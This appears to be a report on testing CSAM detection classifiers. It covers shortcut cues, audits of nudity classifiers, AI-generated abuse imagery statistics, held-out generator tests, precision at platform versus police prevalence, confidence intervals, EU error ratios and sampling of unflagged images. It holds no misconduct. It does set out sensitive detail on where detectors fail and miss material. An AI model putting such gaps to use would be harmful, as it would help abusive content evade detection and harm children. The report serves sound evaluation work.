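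The researchers then checked these findings on real photographs. Pedestrians with the cue scored 0.49 on average and those without it 0.07, a larger gap than in the generated images (0.54 and 0.33). For teachers, the gap was smaller in real photographs (0.25 and 0.23) than in generated images (0.22 and 0.17). Testing with generated images therefore identified the right cues but estimated their strength poorly.

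Combinations of cues were harder for the agent to identify. Li and colleagues made five models that needed two cues together and five that needed either one. The agent found both cues in four of the models that needed them together, but in only one of the models that needed either. When a detector responded to wooden benches or to benches on beaches, the agent concluded that it responded more strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced, so a newer version would probably do better.

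This method can't be applied unchanged to a CSAM classifier. The agent found pairs of cues by generating pictures of the target object with both present, which would be illegal here. An agent that writes its own prompts and looks for high scores could also move towards illegal content without anyone intending it. In a lawful version, the agent would suggest cues in words, and a person would approve each edit from a fixed list. The edits would be applied only to pictures already known to be harmless.

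### Audits of nudity classifiers

A search of research preprints found no published audit of this kind for a CSAM classifier, though vendors or police may have done some privately. The closest published work is on classifiers that detect nudity and other "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three of these classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs of people from two public collections. They treated every photograph as harmless, so they counted each flag as a false alarm.

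| Classifier | Women, web photos | Men, web photos | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged nearly one in five of the women in the web photographs. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so a test using only such pictures would have missed the problem.

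False alarms on pictures of children also matter because several CSAM systems use a nudity or pornography detector as one half of their decision. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15 and 4.0% of those of adults aged 30 to 64. NSFW-CNN flagged 1.1% and 0.4%, but the CLIP-classifier flagged children less often than these adults (1.2% against 3.5%). The paper's text says that the CLIP-classifier flagged children more often than any other age group, but its table contradicts this. There were only 745 pictures of children, so 1.1% is eight pictures. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies with no clothes or only a nappy. In a system that combines a nudity detector with a child detector, the child detector would not prevent these false alarms, because the pictures do show children.

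The audit compares different photographs, so the gap between women and men may not be due to gender alone. Clothing, pose and framing may differ too, and some of the web photographs may have deserved a flag. Hirota and colleagues found that in COCO a program could guess a person's gender correctly 76% of the time from a list of the objects in the picture. Editing would give a clearer answer, because a tester could alter only the face and hair of a clothed adult and see whether the score changed.

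The direction of the bias also varies between classifiers. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes, all of which they considered harmless. NudeNet's flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, and the dating app Bumble's flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. Yahoo's, which researchers have often used on CSAM, showed almost no difference but flagged over a third of both. Bumble's classifier had the fewest false alarms overall, but it missed 28% of a set of real pornography, so it was less likely to flag nudity of any kind.

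### Why heatmaps are weaker evidence

Leu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the score. One way to make such a map is to hide random patches and record how the score changes. The maps often highlighted women's faces, and in one picture the classifier seemed to respond more to a woman's face than to a man beside her who was wearing much less. Pictures of people eating and close-ups of hands also caused false alarms, as they did for the Polish model.

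A map shows where the classifier responds but not why. When it highlights the mouth of someone eating, the classifier could be responding to the open mouth, the food or how close the camera is. Editing the image can separate these causes by replacing the food with a cup, closing the mouth or showing more of the room.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues criticise the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time and assuming that people can see the cue. They instead rank the regions of each picture by influence, combine the rankings over a whole test set, and compare the classifier with two others, one trained on the same task with balanced data and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute. This replaces impressions from a few pictures with a statistical test, but the evidence is still only a correlation. For a CSAM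 classifier, a custodian would have to train the balanced model on real images.

### Masking images that a custodian already holds

Custodians could use a related method on real CSAM by hiding part of each image before the classifier scores it. This only removes content, so it creates no new depiction. It could also test how the background affects the score when a child and sexual content are both present, which edits to lawful pictures cannot do. This is a proposal rather than an established practice, although some police force may already have tried it.

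The custodian would run the classifier on each image whole, then with the background hidden, then with the people hidden. RCPD, the Brazilian police collection, already has boxes drawn around people, so software could do the masking without anyone opening the files. If the classifier flagged 84% of the CSAM images when whole, 80% with the background hidden and 5% with the people hidden, it would be relying mainly on the people. If it still flagged 50% with the people hidden, it would probably be using the background.

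The custodian would need to mask the other images in the same way. If the classifier flagged 50% of ordinary pictures with the people hidden, it would probably be reacting to the mask. Agarwal and colleagues note that results can depend on what fills the hidden area, such as black patches, noise or blur, so the custodian should try more than one. Their own method leaves the picture unchanged and stops the model from using information from the chosen area. This avoids the problem but requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor may refuse.

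Testing small pieces of background would be even simpler. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained models on whole photographs of crops, weeds and flowers, then tested them on squares of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and the centre. The models did better than chance on six of eight collections, and substantially better on four. In some cases, unequal class sizes accounted for much of the above-chance accuracy. A custodian who tried this with corner squares should therefore use equal numbers of CSAM and other images.

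Even then, a good score on the corners would show only that the classifier can use the background when it has nothing else. Comparing its results on whole images and on images with the background hidden would better test whether it uses the background when the rest of the image is visible. However, someone authorised would first have to open a small sample to confirm that the masks cover the right areas.

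## Do results on seized photographs hold for AI-generated images?

RCPD, the Brazilian police collection, dates from 2018, several years before people could easily generate a realistic picture at home. A classifier that finds 84% of the CSAM in it might find more or less of the generated material that hotlines now receive. We can't tell which from the old score, because the new images differ from the old ones in several ways.

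### What changes when a generator makes the picture

A newly generated image has no earlier copy on a hash list, so only a classifier or a person can find it until a hotline lists it. It is also rarely a near copy of anything in the generator's training data. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, cite a study of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images that found only 109 near copies. Generators can also combine features that never appeared together in their training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on pictures of blond people and, separately, of people in glasses, and the models then produced blond people in glasses.

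Some AI-made images are altered versions of existing pictures. Of the four techniques Mai and colleagues list, face swaps, inpainting (repainting part of a picture) and style transfer start from a picture of a real person, while full synthesis may involve nobody real. An altered photograph can keep the original's camera noise and setting. If the original was an innocent family photograph, a classifier that relies heavily on the scene may wrongly treat the altered version as innocent too.

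The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that analysts could once recognise fully generated images by their overly polished finish, but that this no longer held in 2025. Many images were still glossy, but others were as badly lit and grainy as ordinary photographs. A classifier may still detect differences that people can't see, because camera sensors and image generators leave different patterns in the pixels.

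Generated images also differ from other images in content. In 2025 the largest age group was 7 to 10 in the generated images, compared with 11 to 13 in the others. Generated images were more often in the most severe British category (23% compared with 15%), but also more often in the least severe (64% compared with 50%). Younger children are easier to recognise as children, which should help a classifier, but the least severe images are probably harder to recognise as sexual. A tester who finds different recall on generated images and photographs should therefore compare images of the same age group and severity before attributing the difference to AI generation.

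Generators also change faster than test sets. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and suggests that new open-source video models contributed. A test set completed at the end of 2024 would have contained almost no generated video.

### Reports, confirmed images and training data

Published figures on "AI-related" CSAM count very different things. The main ones come from the IWF, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* and Amazon. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports the IWF's 2026 count.

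| Source | What the figure counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | Reports containing realistic generated CSAM | 2025 | 491 |
| IWF | Confirmed generated images | 2025 | 4,586 |
| IWF | Confirmed generated videos | 2025 | 3,443 |
| Free Press Journal | Generated images confirmed by the IWF | January to June 2026 | 6,310 |
| NCMEC | Reports with any link to generative AI | 2025 | over 400,000 |
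| NCMEC | Images and videos that staff labelled AI-generated | 2023 to 2025 | over 158,000 |
| Amazon | Suspected CSAM in AI training data | 2025 | 1,098,047 |
| Amazon | The same, confirmed after human review | 2025 | 4,376 |

IWF staff assess each image before counting it. In 2025 they confirmed 4,586 generated images as CSAM, about 1% of all the images they confirmed that year. The IWF's two-year total implies about 7,000 generated still images in 2024, so stills fell by about a third in 2025 while video grew. The count of stills for the first half of 2026 is already higher than for all of 2025. These totals partly depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, so they don't measure how common generated CSAM is online.

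NCMEC's figure of 400,000 counts reports, most of which don't establish that anyone generated an image. Over 200,000 lacked enough information to tell how AI was involved. Over 145,000 concerned people who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, and over 30,000 concerned attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt. Only about 7,000 concerned users generating or possessing generated CSAM, and another 12,000 concerned CSAM that companies had found in training data.

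NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* had given a total of 1.5 million, including more than 1.1 million training-data reports from Amazon. Amazon then reviewed its reports, found that 99.60% were false positives and withdrew them. NCMEC's total fell by about the number Amazon withdrew, though NCMEC doesn't explain the drop.

An Amazon spokesperson said in NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026) that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports were of hash matches in training data, and Amazon had deliberately set the matching threshold to flag too much. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* criticises news stories that treated such detections as evidence of a surge in generated images.

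Altered photographs of real children are harder to count. According to ESCB (2026), Report Remove, a British service for under-18s run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, received 420 reports of suspected faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. By the end of June, the service had confirmed as CSAM and acted on 268 reports involving suspected fakes. Some of the suspected fakes may come from ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

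### Has anyone measured it?

A search of research preprints found no test of a CSAM classifier on AI-generated CSAM. Vendors and hotlines may have run such tests, and may have published some elsewhere. Kale and colleagues write that even organisations with lawful access to CSAM have no public benchmark for evaluating their classifiers. Several of these researchers work at Thorn, which develops classifiers, so they would probably know if one existed.

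The closest measurement found is for ordinary sexual content. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compares image-safety classifiers on real pictures from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and generated pictures from Lexica, an online gallery. Three filters for sexual content, including NudeNet's, had F1 scores between 0.650 and 0.833 on the real images and between 0.596 and 0.727 on the generated ones. They often missed nudity in an artistic style, and classifiers also made errors on pictures arranged in a grid. Grids also occur outside Lexica, and made up 180 of the IWF's 4,586 generated images.

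The drop is weak evidence about CSAM classifiers. The researchers studied these three filters more closely because they had done worse on generated images, so they may not be typical. The two collections also differed in content, and F1 depends on how common the target images are. Generators have improved a great deal since 2024. Their images now look more like photographs, which could make them easier to classify for a model trained on photographs, or harder to recognise as generated.

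### Two opposite failures

A classifier trained on photographs may have learned cues that generated images lack. If most of its CSAM examples were phone pictures taken in dim, untidy rooms, it may score a generated image with smooth lighting and a tidy room lower, and so miss CSAM that a person would recognise immediately.

Trying to fix this can cause the opposite failure. Suppose a custodian adds 500 generated CSAM images to the training data, while all the harmless examples remain photographs. Every generated picture in the collection is now CSAM, so the classifier may learn to flag anything that looks generated. On a test set drawn from the same collection, its recall on generated CSAM could be close to 100% with no extra false alarms. The fault would show up only in tests on harmless generated pictures, such as a cartoonish landscape or a portrait of an adult.

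Anyone who can run the classifier can test for this second failure lawfully. The tester collects ordinary photographs, writes a plain caption for each, and uses several mainstream generators to make pictures from the captions. Each photograph then has generated counterparts with roughly the same content. The photographs and generated pictures should have the same size, file format and compression. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the effect of these differences for an effect of the generated look.

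Family scenes need more care because the image generator may add content that nobody requested. The captions should describe only clothed people doing everyday things, and using pictures that somebody has already checked is safer than generating new ones in bulk. There is no need to generate new portraits, because Kireev and colleagues list public collections of synthetic children's faces.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for 2,000 pictures of each kind:

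| Lawful pictures | Photographs flagged | Generated pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landscapes and objects | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Clothed adults | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Family scenes | 0.9% | 7.5% |

This classifier flags 150 of the generated family scenes but only 18 of the photographs. A tester who used only landscapes would have seen six false alarms and might have dismissed them. To check whether the generated look causes the difference, rather than the content, the tester can make null edits of the photographs of landscapes and adults. If the edited versions also score higher than the originals, the classifier is probably reacting to traces left by the generator.

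Even if the classifier flags generated and photographed pictures equally often, the shortcut could still affect sexual images. Where the law allows, a tester can check this with generated nudes of people who are clearly adults. But a generated person has only an apparent age, so the tester has to leave out anyone who looks even slightly young, which removes the most difficult negatives.

Developers can also use lawful pictures to look for signs of the first failure. If, in ordinary scenes, the part of a system that detects children recognises 94% of photographed children but only 70% of generated ones, its developer has good reason to expect the system to miss some generated CSAM. A custodian would have to test the system on the illegal images to measure how many it misses.

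### Testing by origin

To measure both failures, a custodian needs to know each image's origin. Staff should record whether the image is a photograph, an altered photograph, fully generated or of unknown origin, and how they established this. They should also record when the image first arrived and which generator made it, if known.

That last entry matters because the labels are unreliable. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the IWF labels material AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake. The most convincing generated images may therefore be counted as photographs, and recall measured on the labelled ones may not apply to them. Platforms' own labels are even less complete. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000. Some generators, including Amazon's,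 add an invisible watermark, but studies cited by Mai and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether fine-tuning a model can remove it. A watermark is therefore useful evidence that an image is generated, but an image without one may also be generated.

The custodian then matches the harmless images to the CSAM by origin. If 20% of the CSAM in the test set is generated, 20% of the harmless images should be too, preferably by the same generators. A program that flags every generated image and nothing else then has a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If all the harmless images were photographs, its balanced accuracy would be 60%.

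Next, the custodian keeps some generators out of the training data. If images from one generator are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can do well by recognising that generator's traces. Mai and colleagues note that people often customise a general model with small add-on files, so two generators with different names may share most of their parts. Holding out every version built on the same base model is safer. When the generator is unknown, a split by date is the best substitute. The developer could train on images that arrived before January 2026 and test on those that arrived later, though some of the later arrivals will be old images that were slow to reach the custodian.

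Images from the same report should also stay together. The IWF's 491 reports in 2025 contained 8,029 criminal images and videos, or about 16 each, and its analysts sometimes see large sets of generated images showing the same child. If each report contributes $m$ images and the results within a report have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

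independent ones. With 800 images from 50 reports and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), this is about 145. At a recall of 60%, the margin of error is then about eight percentage points instead of three.

### A good average can hide a bad result

Suppose a custodian runs a classifier on 10,000 CSAM images, of which 1% are fully generated, and gets these invented results:

| Origin | CSAM images | Flagged | Recall |
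|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,700 | 8,924 | 92% |
| Altered photographs | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Generated, generators seen in training | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Generated, newer generators | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,126 | 91.3% |

The classifier misses nearly two-thirds of the images from newer generators, yet its overall recall is 91.3%. Overall recall would still have been 90.6% if the classifier had missed all 100 generated images. If images from newer generators grew to 20% of the CSAM on a platform and everything else stayed in proportion, overall recall would fall to about 80% with no change to the classifier.

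The 35% comes from only 40 images, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, or more if the images came from only a few reports. A custodian should include more generated images than their natural share and report results for each origin separately. The custodian should also break down the false-positive rate by origin, because a classifier that flags every generated image would have perfect recall in the two generated rows.

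### Why old results can't be reweighted

Testers sometimes adjust an old result to a new mix of images instead of running a new test. They measure recall $R_k$ in each group $k$ of the old set, then weight it by that group's share $w_k$ of the new images:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

This method works well if only the proportions of the groups change. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the CSAM photographs of children under 11 and 80% of those of older children. If 40% of the old set shows children under 11, overall recall is 86%. If 70% of a new set of photographs shows children under 11, the method correctly predicts recall of about 90.5%.

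If the new images are generated, the same calculation still predicts 90.5%, since generated images show younger children more often. But this assumes the classifier does equally well on generated and photographed children of the same age, and testing on the old photographs can't confirm this. If the classifier finds only 35% of the generated images, the prediction is off by more than 55 percentage points and in the wrong direction.

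The tester could instead treat generated images as a separate group, but an old set without any gives no value for that group's recall. It could be anything from 0% to 100%. If generated images make up a share $g$ of the new CSAM, and recall on photographs is still $R_p$, all the tester can say is that

$$(1-g)R_p \;\le\; R_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1-g)R_p + g$$

If a classifier has 92% recall on photographs and 20% of the target images are AI-generated, its overall recall is between 73.6%, if it detects none of the generated images, and 93.6%, if it detects all of them. The width of this range always equals the share of generated images, $g$, so testing more photographs would not narrow it.

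A few generated images in the old set hardly help. If there are five and the tester weights them to count for 20% of the total, each one accounts for four percentage points of the result. One chance detection would then change the estimate more than hundreds of photographs. All five might also come from a generator that people have stopped using. A custodian could learn much more by running the classifier on a few hundred recent generated images from many reports.

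## What do error rates mean in live use?

A custodian's test measures a classifier's recall and false-positive rate. A platform also needs to know the prevalence, the share of target images in the stream it scans, to work out how many of its flags will be correct.

### One classifier, two streams

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

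Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A platform runs it on uploads, where one image in 100,000 is CSAM, and a police force runs it on seized devices, where one image in ten is CSAM.

| | Platform | Seized devices |
|---|---|---|
| Images scanned | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| CSAM images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CSAM images flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Other images flagged | 99,999 | 9 |
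| Precision | 0.9% | 99.0% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns. But the platform scans so many harmless pictures that wrongly flagging one in a thousand of them produces 111 false alarms for every correct flag.

Real prevalence may be lower still. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects figures from companies that scan private messages. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000, though the true prevalence is higher by whatever Microsoft missed. LinkedIn found three CSAM images in two years among more than 46 million from the EU. At Microsoft's volume, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 26,000 false alarms a day, roughly the number of CSAM items the company identified in all of 2024.

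The report also repeats Thorn's claim that users can set its classifier to a precision of 99%, which the European Commission equates with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a recall of 90%, the two figures can both be correct only if about one scanned image in ten is CSAM, as on the seized devices above. On the platform, a classifier with that false-positive rate has a precision below 1%.

More than 800 scientists made a broader objection in an open letter, summarised in Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). They argue that current systems can't reliably detect known or new CSAM among hundreds of millions of users, and that they produce many false positives and false negatives. At that scale, classifiers would produce many false positives unless their false-positive rate were closer to one in a million than one in a thousand. By the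 companies' own figures, matching produces few.

### Two thresholds and two tests

The platform in the example needs a false-positive rate of about nine in a million for half of its flags to be correct at 90% recall. It would have to raise the threshold, which lowers recall. If recall fell to 50% and the false-positive rate to one in a million, the classifier would flag 500 CSAM images and 100 other images, a precision of 83%. The platform would miss half of the CSAM, but its reviewers could keep up with the flags.

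The police have reason to lower the threshold instead. If doing so raised recall to 98% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the classifier would flag 980 CSAM images and 900 others. Only 52% of the flags would be correct, but officers would open 1,880 pictures instead of 10,000, and the number of missed CSAM images would fall from 100 to 20.

The two users therefore need different tests. A platform mainly needs to show that the false-positive rate is tiny, which takes millions of lawful pictures like the ones its users send. Three million pictures without a false alarm would only just support a rate of one in a million, by the bound for zero errors used in Apple's case. RCPD, the Brazilian police collection, has 1,302 negatives, which is too few to show that a classifier is accurate enough for a platform, since a single false alarm amounts to a rate of 0.08%.

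For police triage, 1,302 negatives are enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 10%, provided they resemble the images officers find on devices. Recall at the low threshold police will use is harder to establish, and measuring it requires real CSAM.

### How precise is a recall of 84%?

A fifth of RCPD's 836 CSAM images is about 167. (The test split drawn up by Ernesto and colleagues seems to contain 156, which makes little difference here.) If a classifier finds a share $\hat R$ of $n$ independent CSAM images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

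$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}}$$

For a recall of 84% on 167 images, this is 5.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 78% to 90%.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for recall near 100%. If a classifier finds 19 of 20 images, it gives an interval from 85% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat R + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

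If a classifier detects 19 of 20 target images, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 76% to 99%. A custodian who reports recall separately for boys or for teenagers will often have groups this small.

Both formulas treat every image as a separate trial, but a classifier that misses one picture in a series will probably miss the next one too. The usual correction is the design effect, the divisor in the earlier formula for generated images from the same report:

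$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With series of $m = 5$ images and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ within each series, the design effect $D$ is 3, so the 167 images give about as much information as 56 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$, from 5.6 to 9.6 points, and the classifier's true recall could be anywhere between about 74% and 94%.

Series in real collections vary in size, and one large series can do more damage than many small ones. When sizes differ, $m$ should be the average series size weighted by images:

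$$m = \frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Suppose the 167 images consist of 24 series of five images and one series of 47. The average series has 6.7 images, but the average weighted by series size is 16.8. At the same correlation, the design effect is 8.9 and the margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

A custodian can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for recall without knowing the correlation in advance. Software draws whole series at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many series as the original, and then recalculates recall. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for the correlation within series. This method needs only each image's series number and whether it was flagged, so nobody has to open a file. With only a few series, though, even this interval tends to be too narrow.

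The spread between rounds of cross-validation is a poor guide to how much a classifier's recall might change on a new collection. Ernesto and colleagues report an average recall of 87.5% over five rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If researchers assign images at random, each large series ends up in several of the five parts, so the parts are similarly difficult. Recall can then be similar in every round but different on a new collection.

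To reduce the margin of error to two percentage points at a recall of 84%, custodians would need about 1,290 independent CSAM images. If the images come in series of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each series, custodians would need about 3,870, more than four times the number of CSAM images in RCPD.

### What reviewing the flags can measure

A classifier in live use processes far more images than any test set contains. People who review the images it flags can measure its precision. If the company also knows how many images were scanned, it can estimate the false-positive rate, because almost all scanned images are harmless. But reviewers see only the images the classifier flagged, so they can't measure recall, no matter how many images are scanned.

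The main official figures come from the EU. Its privacy rules restrict the scanning of private messages, but since 2021 a temporary exemption has let companies scan voluntarily for CSAM if they report their errors each year. The European Commission asked for errors by type of technology, but the companies supplied only combined figures, calculated in different ways:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the error ratio measures |
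|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, out of all matches |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored or account actions reversed, out of all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account actions reversed, out of appeals (zero out of zero in both years) |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | None | None | The company said it had too little data |

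Only Google's ratio is a straightforward measure of precision. Reviewers confirmed 1,824 of 1,834 matches in 2024, or 99.5%, which is good evidence against the scientists' claim that matching produces many false positives. The other ten could be false matches, mistakes on the hash list or mistakes by the reviewers. Google did not report how many items it scanned, so outsiders cannot calculate its false-positive rate. Microsoft reported how many items it scanned but did not report an error ratio.

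The European Commission quotes an error rate of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. That figure presumably counts errors per upload or per comparison, while Google's half a percent counts errors per match, so the two do not conflict.

Meta's ratio counts only the mistakes that Meta corrected. In 2024 users appealed against about 76,900 of the 1.5 million decisions, and Meta restored some 1,800 items, 2.3% of those appealed. People who had shared innocent pictures were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among decisions that nobody appealed against may well be lower. Meta calculates its ratio as if that rate were zero, which is unlikely. The ratio also doesn't separate matching errors from classifier errors.

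Yubo, a social app, is the only company whose figures exclude known material, and its errors came from classifiers. However, five out of six cases it identified in 2024 concerned people soliciting children, and its error ratio describes grooming alerts. The report therefore contains no error rate for an image classifier alone.

### When the reviewer is wrong too

Human reviewers can also wrongly confirm a flagged image. In August 2022 the New York Times reported on two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, who had photographed their toddler sons' infections for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures, closed the fathers' accounts and reported the men. Police investigated and cleared both, but Google did not restore the accounts.

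The pictures were new, so they could not have been on a hash list, and a classifier made the original error. Google says its staff review new material before the company acts, so human review failed as well. An error ratio like the one Google reports to the EU would count both cases as correct, because it is measured against the reviewer's decision.

Google's appeals data may reflect the same gap. In 2024, the company reinstated 19 accounts in the EU but counted only ten unconfirmed matches. It may have reinstated some accounts for other reasons, such as finding that they had been hacked.

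Police can skip human review altogether. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, describes how the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, accused a hosting company of distributing CSAM because of two legal YouTube videos. He concludes that nobody at the BKA had checked the videos, and the BKA admitted the mistake only after he asked about it. The accusation went out because human review failed, whatever system first flagged the videos. Amazon had also failed to review the hash matches that it reported and later withdrew.

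### Half of the reports to Germany

The most quoted figures on false alarms come from the BKA, which receives NCMEC's reports for Germany. According to the BKA (2025), NCMEC sent 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48%) were not. A parliamentary question printed with the Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, just under half of that year's total.

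The BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* mentions more than 100,000 relevant reports for 2025 but gives no total. Security.NL's *Duitse politie* says the BKA found most of that year's reports not criminally relevant. It also quotes Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, as saying that the system wrongly exposed 113,000 private photos, videos and chats. If his figure counts reports rather than individual items, about 47% of reports were relevant.

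The software may have been right about many of the remaining reports, which Breyer calls false alarms. American companies report under American law, and the BKA then applies German law. Sweden told the European Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law. The German totals also include reports from the public and reports about grooming, and they don't separate legal differences from errors in matching, classification or review. The totals are a fair measure of how much irrelevant private material reaches the police, which is a serious problem in itself, but they are almost useless for estimating a classifier's precision.

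Later stages of an investigation are even worse as labels for whether a report was correct. The BKA passed cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, which is about 8% of the number of reports. The share of correct reports may be higher, because several reports can concern one user and police can't identify every suspect.

Prosecutors may also drop a case in which the image really is CSAM. A 2024 reform restored German prosecutors' power to do this when guilt is minor. The German government gives the examples of someone whose phone automatically saved a picture from a group chat, and of parents who forwarded material found on their child's phone to warn a school. A tester who labelled those images by the outcome of the case would count the classifier's correct flags as false alarms.

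The number of reports is no guide to recall either. It depends heavily on which services scan, so it can fall even when a classifier's recall stays the same. NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell from 1.34 million in 2023 to 0.95 million in 2024. Reports from chat, messaging and email services fell by more than half, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose. NCMEC attributes part of the drop to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

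The EU exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, the BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports but still received more than 500 a day after the lapse. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning on other legal grounds. The BKA said that reports had declined slightly, within the usual fluctuations, and that it could not yet link the decline to the lapse. The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reports that in July, EU ministers approved a new exemption until 3 April 2028. The new exemption excludes services with end-to-end encryption, and negotiations on a permanent law continue.

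### Sampling the images that nobody flagged

To estimate recall in live use, someone has to look for CSAM among the images the classifier passed over. Suppose reviewers have confirmed $T$ correct flags and $N$ images remain unflagged. They open a random sample of $n$ of those and find $x$ that are CSAM. The estimated number of missed images is $Nx/n$, so

$$\hat R = \frac{T}{T + N\,x/n}$$

On the platform in the first example, the classifier finds 900 CSAM images and misses 100. The missed images make up about one in a million of the nearly 100 million unflagged images, so a random sample of a million unflagged images would contain no CSAM 37% of the time. The platform would then estimate a recall of 100%, though finding no CSAM in the sample is compatible with a recall as low as 75%.

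A sample of ten million would contain about ten missed images. A count of ten has a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for the expected count runs from 4.8 to 18.4, which puts recall between 83% and 95%. At two seconds per image, the review would take one person about 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

The police could get the same precision by checking about 900 unflagged images. The classifier leaves 9,091 images on their seized devices unflagged, and 100 of those are CSAM, so a sample of 909 would contain about ten. Investigators with lawful access to the devices can already open these images, so the police could make this check a routine part of triage. They should sample across many cases, because missed images from the same series are not independent.

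On a platform, privacy is a bigger obstacle than the labour of reviewing the sample. All but about ten of the ten million pictures would be lawful, and they would include family albums, medical pictures and intimate pictures adults had sent each other. Nobody would have had reason to suspect the people in them. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known material and to content flagged by users or trusted organisations. Having employees read random unflagged messages would go much further than the scanning Parliament wanted to restrict. Where messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company can't take such a sample.

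Platforms can reduce the number of pictures by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. They divide the unflagged images into groups by score, sample each group at a different rate, and add up the estimates:

$$\text{missed} \approx \sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose 60 of the 100 missed images are among the million that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 100,000 from that group would contain about six of them. The other 40 are among almost 99 million lower-scoring images, and a sample of the same size from that group would most likely contain none. Those 40 may be the most useful for discovering that the classifier relies on a shortcut. For example, a classifier that relies on nudity could give an abuse image without nudity a score near zero, and this kind of sampling would rarely find that image.

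Google told the European Commission that it monitors recall as well as precision, but the Commission's tables contain no recall figure for any company. An easier method, where the law allows it, is to run the classifier on CSAM that reached the platform by another route, such as user reports, and count how much of it the classifier flags. This requires no search through innocent people's pictures. But offenders who exchange new images in private are unlikely to report each other, so recall on reported images may be quite different from recall on unreported images.

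## How can an outsider check a vendor's claims?

A company that buys a classifier normally sees the vendor's description, but not the test or its images. What the buyer can check depends on which figures the vendor publishes and whether outsiders may run the software.

### What suppliers publish

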